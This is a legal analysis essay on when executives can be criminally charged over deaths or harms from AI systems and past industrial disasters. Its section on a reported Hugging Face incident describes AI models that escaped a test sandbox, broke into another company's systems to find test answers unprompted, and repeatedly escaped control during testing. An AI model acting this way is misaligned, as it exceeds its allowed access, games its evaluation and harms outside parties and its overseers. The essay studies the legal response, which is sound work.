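The word "obvious" is an obstacle to prosecution. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist had failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes properly, and the boy died five months later of a condition that a proper examination would have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed the optometrist's conviction, explaining that an obvious risk is one that is already clear, not one that further investigation might reveal. This would help an executive whose engineers only suspected that something was wrong. The chief executive who read the memo is in a worse position, because it described a risk of death in plain words. The defence could still argue that 2 per cent is not "serious", and that only the three months of tests could have made the danger clear.

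Broughton's appeal succeeded on causation. He had failed to get medical help for his girlfriend after she took a drug he gave her at a festival. An expert put her chance of surviving with prompt treatment at 90 per cent, and the court held that this was too low for a jury to be sure his failure had killed her. If the skipped tests had only a 90 per cent chance of finding the fault, the chief executive could make a similar argument. The prosecutor would reply that the release killed people, whatever the tests might have found.

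### When a user or an AI system does the killing

In the hypothetical case, the product simply fails. A frontier model could also cause deaths when someone misuses it or when it acts on its own. The executive could then argue that this later act broke the chain of causation.

English law makes it harder to convict an executive over a death when another person makes the fatal choice. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the defendant prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction because the man had made a free and informed decision. By the same reasoning, a terrorist who used an AI model to help build a weapon would normally break the chain of causation between the model's release and the deaths.

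American courts often look at whether the other person's later act was foreseeable. In 2023 the Michigan Court of Appeals allowed manslaughter charges against James and Jennifer Crumbley, whose 15-year-old son had killed four students with a gun they had bought him. The court considered the shooting reasonably foreseeable from what the parents knew about his state of mind, and juries convicted both of them in 2024. But the Crumbleys had warnings about one boy. A developer usually knows only that some of its many users are dangerous, which is much weaker evidence that it should have foreseen a particular attack.

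An AI system's actions would probably protect the executive less than another person's would, because the rule about free and informed decisions applies only to people. A closer comparison is the case of Marjorie Knoller, who was convicted of homicide even though it was her dogs that killed her neighbour. The defence could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system did.

Prosecutors could have tested this question after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Just Security reports that they found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company or its engineers. They instead charged the backup driver, who had been looking at a streaming device, which is the kind of scapegoating that opponents of personal liability expect.

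### Charges before anyone is hurt

Reckless endangerment avoids the problem of causation because it does not require an injury. Under the Model Penal Code, it is a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury. In a state with such a law, a prosecutor could in principle charge the chief executive on the day of the release.

However, courts disagree about whether the danger has to be real. Pennsylvania courts have held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not enough, because it puts nobody in actual danger. The chief executive could similarly argue that nobody was ever in danger if later tests rule out the failure, because the memo's 2 per cent describes the engineers' uncertainty about whether it would occur. The Code's words "may place" support the opposite view, and the Code presumes danger when someone knowingly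 points a gun at another person, loaded or not.

The defence is weaker when the danger comes from chance events during use. If an AI system running a chemical plant has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a fatal accident, the plant's neighbours are in danger even in years without an accident.

Reckless endangerment also has practical limits as a charge. Some states, including California, have no general law against it. Where it is only a misdemeanour, the maximum sentence is typically a year in prison, which is little for risking 500 lives. A prosecutor may also never learn of the memo if there is no disaster to investigate.

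England has a potentially stronger offence in section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, which makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly create a risk of serious harm to the public. The maximum sentence is ten years, but a defendant who proves a reasonable excuse is not guilty. The section replaced the old offence of public nuisance and is best known for its use against disruptive protesters. Applying it to a product release would be novel, but the wording seems broad enough to cover an executive who knowingly exposed the public to a deadly fault. A court would have to decide whether commercial or scientific benefits could be a reasonable excuse.

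### Responsible corporate officers

If the responsible corporate officer doctrine applied, prosecutors would not need to prove that the chief executive had read the memo. The Supreme Court developed this doctrine in two cases under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which makes it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded products.

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company over shipments that were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. An appeal court reversed his conviction, but the Supreme Court restored it in 1943 by five votes to four. The majority held that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act did not require awareness of wrongdoing, and that it covered people with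 a responsible share in the illegal shipment. It left prosecutors, judges and juries to decide who those people were.

*United States v. Park* (1975) gave a clearer test. John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1971 inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about it. Inspectors found more evidence of rodents in March 1972. Park said that he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. The jury convicted him on five counts, for which he paid a total of $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It said prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so.

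An officer can present evidence that they were powerless to prevent the violation. The prosecutor must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer could have prevented it. Courts have interpreted the defence narrowly. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds were getting into a Hawaiian company's food warehouse. The company tried several remedies before solving the problem with a large wire cage. A federal appeal court rejected the defence because the company had not shown why it could not have installed the cage sooner.

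A founder who controls releases could rarely claim powerlessness as a defence, because even if nobody knew how to make a model safe, the founder could still decide not to release it. The defence would be more useful to a head of safety who had tried and failed to stop the release.

The hardest question about the doctrine is whether an officer can go to prison without having known about the violation. Park was only fined $250, so the question did not arise in his case. It arose after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Officials traced the outbreak to eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company, confirmed nearly 2,000 illnesses and estimated that up to 56,000 people might have fallen ill. The owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. The government accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated, but the judge sentenced each of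 them to three months in prison.

The DeCosters argued on appeal that imprisoning them without proof of knowledge violated their right to due process. In 2016 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the sentences by two votes to one. According to the lead opinion, the sentences were short and the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees had done. Judge Raymond Gruender, whose vote was needed for a majority, relied on the trial judge's finding that the two men had been negligent. Judge Arlen Beam dissented because he thought the Constitution did not allow prison without proof of a guilty mind.

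Defenders of such sentences can argue that people who choose to run a food business, and profit from it, take on a duty to protect customers who cannot inspect the food themselves. The objection is that a blameless officer does not deserve the condemnation that comes with a prison sentence. Because the men in *DeCoster* were negligent, the case is reasonable authority for giving careless officers short sentences, but poor authority for imprisoning careful ones.

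Long prison sentences would be harder to defend. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man faced up to ten years for having an unregistered machine gun. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the gun could fire automatically, partly because the penalty was so severe. The ruling interpreted a statute, so Congress could try to write a harsher law, but that law would probably have to be very explicit.

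The larger obstacle for AI is that the doctrine only identifies which people are guilty when a company breaks a particular statute. Some environmental laws, such as the Clean Water Act, expressly cover responsible corporate officers, though prosecutors still have to prove a negligent or knowing violation. No comparable federal statute clearly makes it a crime to build or release a dangerous AI model, and the Illinois safety law has only civil penalties, so an executive whose general-purpose model helped someone make a weapon could not be charged under the doctrine. Software that legally counts as a medical device is an exception, because the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices too. An executive whose company sold an adulterated or misbranded diagnostic system could therefore be charged.

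### Helping someone else commit a crime

When a user commits a crime with an AI system's help, prosecutors can consider whether someone at the company was an accomplice. The usual rule requires an act that helps the crime, done with the purpose of making it succeed, so knowing that some customers will misuse a product is not enough.

In 2018 the Department of Justice charged seven people involved in running Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements. According to Just Security, Backpage's staff rewrote illegal advertisements and coached customers on getting past the site's moderators. The chief executive and another manager pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others. The charges required an intent to promote or facilitate crime, similar to the intent required of an accomplice, though they were not strictly accomplice charges.

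In the other case, prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with distributing drugs for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that the company kept shipping after repeated official warnings and after learning of pharmacy owners' arrests. But FedEx had given these customers the same service as everyone else. The judge doubted that prosecutors could prove it had intended the drugs to be distributed illegally, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial.

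The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorists' use of social media. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and held that providing a generally available service did not meet that standard.

A frontier developer that offers the same model to everyone looks much more like FedEx than Backpage. That would change if its executives learned that a particular group was planning an attack and adapted the model to help, or if they designed a product mainly to attract criminals. New York's lesser offence of criminal facilitation can apply to someone who believes they are probably helping a person who intends to commit a crime. But the belief must be about a particular person, and an executive with millions of anonymous users will rarely have such a belief.

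### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is testing the accomplice theory. On 21 April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had exchanged messages with ChatGPT, and Uthmeier alleges that the chatbot gave specific advice about weapons, timing and location (Law360, *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, 2026). OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility (Fortune, 2026).

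The investigation rests on a Florida rule that treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as being as responsible as the person who commits it. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier argues that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. He has also conceded that it is not one, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. That concession weakens his case, because a person who knowingly gave a gunman detailed advice might well share his purpose, but the law does not recognize any purpose in a chatbot. The prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI shared the gunman's purpose, and there is no public evidence that anyone there knew of Ikner's plan.

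A manslaughter charge would not require proof of that purpose. The prosecutor would instead have to show that somebody at OpenAI was criminally negligent and that Ikner's own decision to shoot did not break the chain of causation. The Crumbley case offers some support on causation, but the parents in that case knew far more about the gunman than OpenAI knew about Ikner.

Uthmeier has said he was considering charges against the corporation, but the investigation could reach individuals. The state's subpoena demanded charts listing OpenAI's executives, directors and senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. In September he said that you "can't lock up a company behind bars" and that his office was examining how far executives were involved, including what they had designed, what they had intended and how much they knew of the crimes (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties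 for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). Those questions are relevant to charging an individual, but asking them does not mean he has found evidence against any executive.

The investigation grew in April to include the murders of two University of South Florida students, after officials learned that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. In late September, Florida asked for limits on OpenAI's development as part of a separate civil suit that also names Sam Altman (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). The state has not announced any criminal charges.

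On 8 September Uthmeier also proposed a law that would make AI companies criminally liable if their products "aid or abet" crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reported that the proposal covers companies that own, control or distribute the product, including those with "practical control" over its design, training or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in Florida.

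As described, the proposal applies only to companies, so executives would not face prison under it. Uthmeier planned to seek its passage in the regular legislative session that starts in March 2027, but his office had not published the full wording when he announced it, as The Capitolist noted in *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The wording would determine what prosecutors must prove. If "aid or abet" keeps its usual meaning, they would still need to prove that somebody intended to help. If the chatbot's output is enough, the company could be guilty despite taking every reasonable precaution, unless the legislature adds a defence like the one in Slabe's proposal.

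### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved no human user whom an executive could have helped. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models apparently broke into Hugging Face to find answers to the test, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI took days to realize that its own models were responsible.

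Suppose an OpenAI executive had approved the test knowing there was a small chance of an escape. There is no public evidence that any executive did so. The available charges would have the following problems.

| Possible charge | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Manslaughter | Nobody died |
| Reckless endangerment | No known danger of death or serious injury |
| Accomplice to a computer crime | No human hacker whom the executive meant to help |
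| Charge as a responsible corporate officer | No statute clearly creates an offence for the doctrine to apply to |
| Unauthorized access to computers | No known intention to enter Hugging Face's systems |

The most plausible charge is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A human who knowingly did what the models did would certainly have broken it, according to Alston & Bird (2026). One part of the Act uses the word "recklessly", and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that prosecutors could call it reckless to set a highly capable model to exploit software flaws while its safeguards are off and it has some connection to the outside world.

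That is a good argument about recklessness, but the offence also requires intentional access. The provision covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. An executive who knowingly accepted a small chance that the models would escape did not, on those facts, intend them to enter anyone's computer. In September, Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but even if he is right, recklessness would not establish intentional access.

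Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991) in support. The court upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a program that spread by itself across university, government and military computers, even though he did not direct it after its release. It held that prosecutors did not need to prove he intended any damage. But Morris intended the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's test environment was meant to keep the models in. A federal rule that punishes anyone who "willfully causes" another to commit a crime has the same limit, because it also requires intent.

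An art project described by Abbott and Sarch falls between the two cases. The artists gave a program $100 in bitcoin each week to buy things from an online marketplace, and in 2015 Swiss police seized it along with the Ecstasy and Hungarian passport it had bought. The artists had deliberately sent it to a market that sold illegal goods, so it was easier to say they had accepted what it might do. The authorities still returned the program and everything except the drugs.

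No court has yet decided how to establish intent when an AI system causes a break-in. In the closest recent ruling, on 5 August, an appeal court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's AI agents had violated the Act, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Those agents were acting for human users who had their own Amazon accounts, so the ruling is of little use in predicting how a court would treat agents that escape from a test.

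An executive order President Trump signed in June directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may make an investigation more likely, but it cannot remove an element of the offence.

English law has a similar gap. The basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to obtain unauthorized access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) considers that intention absent here. A more serious offence in the Act covers people who recklessly create a significant risk of serious damage, and can carry a life sentence if the damage threatens human life. But it applies only if the defendant did something to a computer knowing they had no authority to do it. Approving a test on the company's own machines would not normally qualify.

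California has so far treated the incident as a civil matter. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its tests. The state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit names two OpenAI entities and no executives, but it also lists up to 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice that lets a plaintiff add people later. Public nuisance is also a misdemeanour in California, so a prosecutor could try a minor criminal charge on similar facts.

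The allegations might matter more in a future criminal case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. An executive who missed the signs might have been negligent, and one who saw them and let the tests continue might have been reckless, even if neither intended a break-in.

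OpenAI has also told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. After so many escapes, it is harder to call another one a small risk. Suppose each test has an independent 1 per cent chance of ending in a break-in, and an executive who knows this approves 500 tests. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. The executive could then be practically certain that some outsider's computer would be attacked, and the Model Penal Code defines knowledge of a result as awareness that it is practically certain.

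A court might still refuse to treat that as an intention to enter the affected company's computer. The builder of a skyscraper may be almost sure that someone will be hurt during construction, but does not usually count as having hurt them intentionally. The comparison is weaker if the executive could have prevented the break-ins by disconnecting the tests from the internet and chose not to.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. This complicates the prediction that fear of prosecution will discourage people from putting warnings in writing. An executive who took reasonable precautions has good reason to want a written record, although such a record would be strong evidence against the chief executive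 who read the memo and released the product to beat a competitor.

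## What happened to executives after past disasters

Several prosecutions after real disasters depended on written warnings like the memo in the hypothetical case. In the best-known American cases, the executives who went to prison had lied about a danger or conspired to break specific safety rules, and none was convicted of killing anyone. Italian courts, however, have convicted chief executives over the deaths.

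### Prison for lies and broken rules

Stewart Parnell ran Peanut Corporation of America, a small family business that sold peanut products to food manufacturers. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella from the company's products made more than 700 people ill, and nine died. Parnell knew that some batches had tested positive and that others had been shipped before the results came back. When a delayed test held up an order in 2007, he emailed an employee to "just ship it". The company gave customers certificates saying food was clean when it had tested positive for salmonella or had not been tested.

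In 2014 a federal jury convicted Parnell of fraud, conspiracy, obstructing justice and selling adulterated and misbranded food. The judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison, and an appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence in 2018. Because prosecutors had not charged him with homicide, they did not have to connect a particular death to a particular shipment. The fraud charges also allowed a much longer sentence, since each count of wire fraud carries up to 20 years and each food offence only three. The DeCosters, convicted only of food offences, got three months each.

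Don Blankenship received a far shorter sentence than Parnell after a disaster that killed more people. He was chief executive of Massey Energy, a coal company with several thousand employees. On 5 April 2010 an explosion in its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had found more than 500 violations there in 2009, and Blankenship received daily reports of them. In one of the telephone calls he recorded, he said an internal memo about safety violations would be a terrible document to have to disclose in a lawsuit if a miner died.

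Prosecutors charged Blankenship with conspiring to wilfully break mine safety rules, and with lying to investors and regulators about safety after the explosion. In December 2015 the jury convicted him of the conspiracy but acquitted him of lying. The lying charges were felonies that could have put him in prison for decades, whereas the conspiracy was a misdemeanour. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of one year, plus a $250,000 fine, and his appeals failed. The mine's head of security got three years for lying to investigators and ordering documents destroyed.

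The jury did not have to decide whether the violations had caused the explosion, and prosecutors could in principle have brought the same charge if the mine had never exploded.

### Charges that stopped below the boardroom

Two weeks after the mine explosion, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. The most senior BP employees on duty there were two supervisors, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine. A pressure test had suggested the well was not sealed, but the two men accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings and let the work continue.

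Prosecutors charged each supervisor with 11 counts of involuntary manslaughter and 11 of "seaman's manslaughter", an old federal offence that requires only ordinary negligence. A judge dismissed the seaman's manslaughter charges because the statute covered people who operated the vessel, and the supervisors were in charge of drilling the well. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2015. Later that year prosecutors dropped the involuntary manslaughter charges, saying they could no longer meet the legal standard.

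Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received ten months' probation, while a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence. Another jury acquitted David Rainey, a former BP vice-president, of lying about how much oil was leaking. Nobody went to prison. BP had pleaded guilty to 11 felonies over the deaths, admitting that its two supervisors had been negligent, but prosecutors could not prove that negligence against either man.

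Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the software, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Boeing and prosecutors agreed in the settlement that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

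Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, who had been chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. In 2016, after the software behaved unexpectedly in a simulator, Forkner told a colleague that he had "lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how they had changed the software, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud after about two hours. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors, without admitting it. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request.

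Prosecutors charged no individual over California's Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The fire started in November 2018 when a worn hook broke on a Pacific Gas and Electric transmission line that was nearly a century old. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The district attorney said he did not have enough evidence to charge anyone individually. Many managers had shared responsibility for the line over several decades, which made it hard to show that any one of them had been criminally negligent about the hook.

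Pacific Gas and Electric was fined the maximum, about $3.5 million, or roughly $41,000 for each person who died in the fire. Its chief executive, Bill Johnson, entered the guilty pleas one at a time, but he had joined the company about six months after the fire. The company was already on probation for crimes connected with a gas explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno in 2010, and that earlier conviction had evidently not made its power lines safe. This counts against relying on company convictions alone, although nobody knows whether jailing a manager over San Bruno would have worked better.

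### The executives who were warned about a tsunami

The Fukushima case is the closest of these to the hypothetical one because the executives had written estimates of a rare danger and put off acting on them. In 2002 a Japanese government research body warned that an earthquake capable of causing a large tsunami could happen anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and about 6 per cent for any one stretch. In 2008 a subsidiary of Tokyo Electric Power Company estimated from this assessment that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, according to NEI Magazine.

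Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the company's nuclear division, responded in July 2008 by asking Japan's civil engineering society to study the question. The plant still had no defence against a wave of that size on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami knocked out its cooling systems and three reactors melted down.

The criminal case concerned 44 elderly patients who died during or after their evacuation from a hospital and a nursing home. *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial* (Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama, 2020) explains that Japanese prosecutors normally charge people only when they are almost certain to win, and that prosecutors declined to bring this case. But Japan allows panels of 11 randomly chosen citizens to overrule such decisions. After two panels did so, court-appointed lawyers charged Muto and two other former executives, chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and vice-president Ichiro Takekuro,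 with professional negligence causing death and injury.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final in March 2025, Newsday reported. Katsumata had died the previous October. The courts held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, because the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough. The assessment itself graded confidence in its forecast C on a scale from A to D.

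The trial court also weighed how burdensome the precaution would be. It reasoned that only shutting the plant down would certainly have prevented the accident, and it wanted a more solid prediction before finding that the executives had a duty to do so. The hypothetical chief executive would find it harder to use this defence, because three months of testing is a much smaller sacrifice than a shutdown.

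Johnson and colleagues consider the disaster far more predictable than the courts did, because large tsunamis had struck that coast in 869, 1611, 1793, 1896 and 1933. The 2008 estimate is better evidence against the executives, because they had to judge how high a wave might be at one particular plant and the estimate was about that plant. The earlier tsunamis are good reason to expect another one somewhere along the coast. Johnson and colleagues also argue that the trial was worth holding despite the acquittals, because it brought out facts that the company had concealed or denied.

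Shareholders sued the executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them, including the three criminal defendants, to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen (about $97 billion), which was far beyond their means. The sum covered the company's losses, including 1.6 trillion yen for decommissioning the plant and 4.6 trillion for decontamination and other measures, according to *News Watch*, the newsletter of the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. Most of the rest was compensation to victims.

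The District Court found the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable. It held that nuclear operators have a duty to prevent an accident even if one is unlikely, according to The Asahi's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award. Judge Toshikazu Kino accepted that the company should have respected the assessment, but thought it too weak to justify requiring major construction work quickly. The shareholders had appealed to the Supreme Court by July 2025.

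Civil claimants in Japan have a lighter burden of proof than prosecutors, but the shareholders lost in the High Court for much the same reason that the prosecution failed. The main disagreement was over how seriously a responsible manager should take a disputed forecast of a very rare and very destructive event. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the law professor Hamabe favours the District Court's answer and fears that the High Court's approach will lead directors to think they can neglect precautions without being held accountable.

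Hamabe also reports that the High Court suggested something that may limit the damage: courts should consider holding the company's current directors liable if a similar accident happened again. On that view, the first disaster serves as a warning, so courts can excuse executives more easily for the first catastrophe of its kind than for later ones.

### Convictions over the deaths themselves

In December 2007, a fire at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers. The plant was due to close, and Harald Espenhahn, chief executive of the group's Italian steel subsidiary, had postponed spending on fire safety there. He knew about the danger because the group had set aside money for fire prevention after a serious fire at one of its German plants the year before. In 2011, a Turin court convicted him of intentional homicide and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years in prison.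 It concluded that he had foreseen that workers might die and had accepted that risk to save money.

An appeal court disagreed about Espenhahn's state of mind and reduced the offence to a serious form of negligent homicide. Italy's highest criminal court upheld that decision in 2014, reasoning that accepting a risk amounts to intent only if the person would have gone ahead even if certain that the deaths would follow. Espenhahn had recognized the danger but trusted there would be no fire. The hypothetical chief executive could say the same about the 2 per cent, and would probably be guilty in Italy of negligent rather than intentional killing.

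The courts also convicted Espenhahn of deliberately failing to install safety equipment, which is a separate crime in Italy. His final sentence, in 2016, was nine years and eight months. By then he was in Germany, where courts cut the term to five years, the German maximum for negligent killing. He began serving it in 2020 and was allowed out during the day to work.

The trial over Genoa's Morandi bridge was much larger. On 14 August 2018, a 200-metre section of the motorway bridge fell, killing 43 people. Prosecutors blamed years of neglected maintenance and charged 57 people, including managers from the motorway's operator, Autostrade per l'Italia, and its engineering company, SPEA, as well as transport ministry officials. The defendants blamed a construction defect, according to The Malta Independent's *Former CEO of Italian highway operator handed 12-year sentence* (2026).

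On 16 July 2026, after four years of hearings, the court convicted 32 of them and imposed prison terms totalling more than 177 years. It acquitted 24 others of the charges connected with the collapse, and one defendant had died, according to Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026). Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's former chief executive, received 12 years for negligently causing the collapse and for vehicular homicide, an offence that Italy created in 2016 mainly to punish dangerous drivers. He was already serving six years over a 2013 coach crash that killed 40 people on another Autostrade motorway.

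Autostrade's former number three, Michele Donferri Mitelli, received a longer sentence (11 years) than its former number two, Paolo Berti (five and a half years), according to Giornale di Brescia's *Ponte Morandi, l’ex ad di Autostrade Castellucci condannato a 12 anni*. Donferri Mitelli had been in charge of maintenance, which probably explains the difference. Autostrade and SPEA had already left the case by agreeing to pay about 30 million euros, according to Xinhua's *Former Italian highway company CEO sentenced to 12 years* (2026).

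What Castellucci knew is still in dispute. A lawyer for victims' families argues that the problem had been obvious since 1993, when work began to strengthen the bridge's other two pylons, built to the same design as the one that later fell. Gianni Mion, a former head of the holding company that controlled Autostrade, testified that senior managers had discussed a risk of collapse at a meeting in 2010. Castellucci's lawyers maintain that nobody ever reported a safety risk, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ponte Morandi*.

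It is too early to know which evidence persuaded the judges, who have until 12 January 2027 to file their written reasons, according to Zazoom's *Processo ponte Morandi il presidente del collegio ottiene proroga per le motivazioni* (2026). Castellucci's lawyers have said they will appeal. Italian prison sentences normally take effect only once appeals are over, and appeals can shorten them considerably, as happened in the ThyssenKrupp case.

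### Where prosecutions succeeded and failed

The table separates charges of causing death from charges of lying or breaking a specific rule.

| Disaster | Deaths | Most senior person tried | Result on causing death | Result on other charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation of America | 9 | Head of the company | No charge | Guilty of fraud, obstruction and food offences |
| Upper Big Branch | 29 | Chief executive | No charge | Guilty of conspiring to break safety rules; not guilty of lying |
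| Deepwater Horizon | 11 | Former vice-president | Charges against two rig supervisors dismissed or dropped | Vice-president not guilty of lying; one supervisor guilty of a pollution offence, the other not guilty |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 | Chief technical pilot | No charge | Not guilty of fraud |
| Camp Fire | 85 | Nobody | Company pleaded guilty | Company pleaded guilty to starting the fire |
| Fukushima | 44 | Former chairman | Two executives not guilty; the chairman died before the final ruling | No charge |
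| ThyssenKrupp, Turin | 7 | Chief executive of the Italian subsidiary | Guilty of negligent homicide | Guilty of deliberately omitting safety equipment |
| Morandi bridge | 43 | Former chief executive | Guilty, subject to appeal | Guilty of negligently causing the collapse, subject to appeal |

Charges of lying or breaking rules appeal to American prosecutors because a jury deciding whether Parnell sent out false certificates does not have to weigh a product's benefits against its risks. But lying can be hard to prove, and juries acquitted Blankenship, Rainey and Forkner of it. Parnell's prosecutors had the false certificates, his emails, and former managers who pleaded guilty and testified against him. The Italian convictions fit this pattern of charging lies and broken rules less well, because those courts punished executives for negligently causing deaths.

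One possible reason for the difference is that Italian prosecutors must bring charges when they learn of an offence, while American and Japanese prosecutors may decline, as Johnson and colleagues point out. This helps explain why Italian chief executives stand trial, but not why judges convict them. Italian law also makes it a crime to negligently cause a disaster, which probably matters at least as much.

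The head of a small company is also easier to convict, because the person who reads the test results may be the one who orders the shipment. Parnell and the DeCosters fit this explanation. Blankenship ran a much larger company, but he supervised it closely and recorded himself doing so. Espenhahn and Castellucci also ran large businesses. Size therefore seems to matter mainly because it separates the chief executive from safety decisions. The chief executive of a large AI developer might have little of that protection if he personally directs its safety policies and product releases, as Florida alleges Sam Altman does.

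Among these cases, only the Fukushima prosecution failed because nobody could have foreseen the disaster. The main charges against the rig supervisors failed partly because of a statute's wording. In the Boeing and Camp Fire cases, it was hard to prove that any particular person was culpable. In most of the successful cases, the danger was familiar, and somebody had already found salmonella, cited the mine or decided to postpone the fire precautions.

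Fukushima is the only one of the eight cases in which the executives' defence rested on the rarity of a natural event, and one case is too few to establish a rule. But it may be the best guide to a first catastrophe from a new technology, because the warnings beforehand would probably be estimates that other experts disputed, as they were at Tokyo Electric.

All of these cases moved slowly. The first verdict over the Morandi bridge collapse took almost eight years, and the Fukushima acquittals became final 14 years after the meltdown. An executive deciding whether to delay a product may not worry much about a criminal sentence that far away.

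### How often prosecutors charge individuals

Eight famous cases chosen for their differences cannot show how often executives face charges. Investigations that end without charges get little attention, and so do companies whose managers heeded a warning and prevented a disaster.

In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett made a more systematic count, examining 306 agreements between 2001 and 2014 in which American federal prosecutors settled a criminal case against a company without convicting it. Boeing's 2021 settlement was of this kind. Prosecutors also charged at least one individual in 104 of the 306 cases (34 per cent). They charged 414 people in all, most of them middle managers rather than senior executives.

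Prosecutors charged no individuals in about two-thirds of Garrett's cases. This is more striking because the companies had settled, often after promising to help investigators, which should have made it easier to find evidence against their staff. Most of the cases concerned fraud, bribery and other business crimes, so the figure for safety disasters could be higher or lower.

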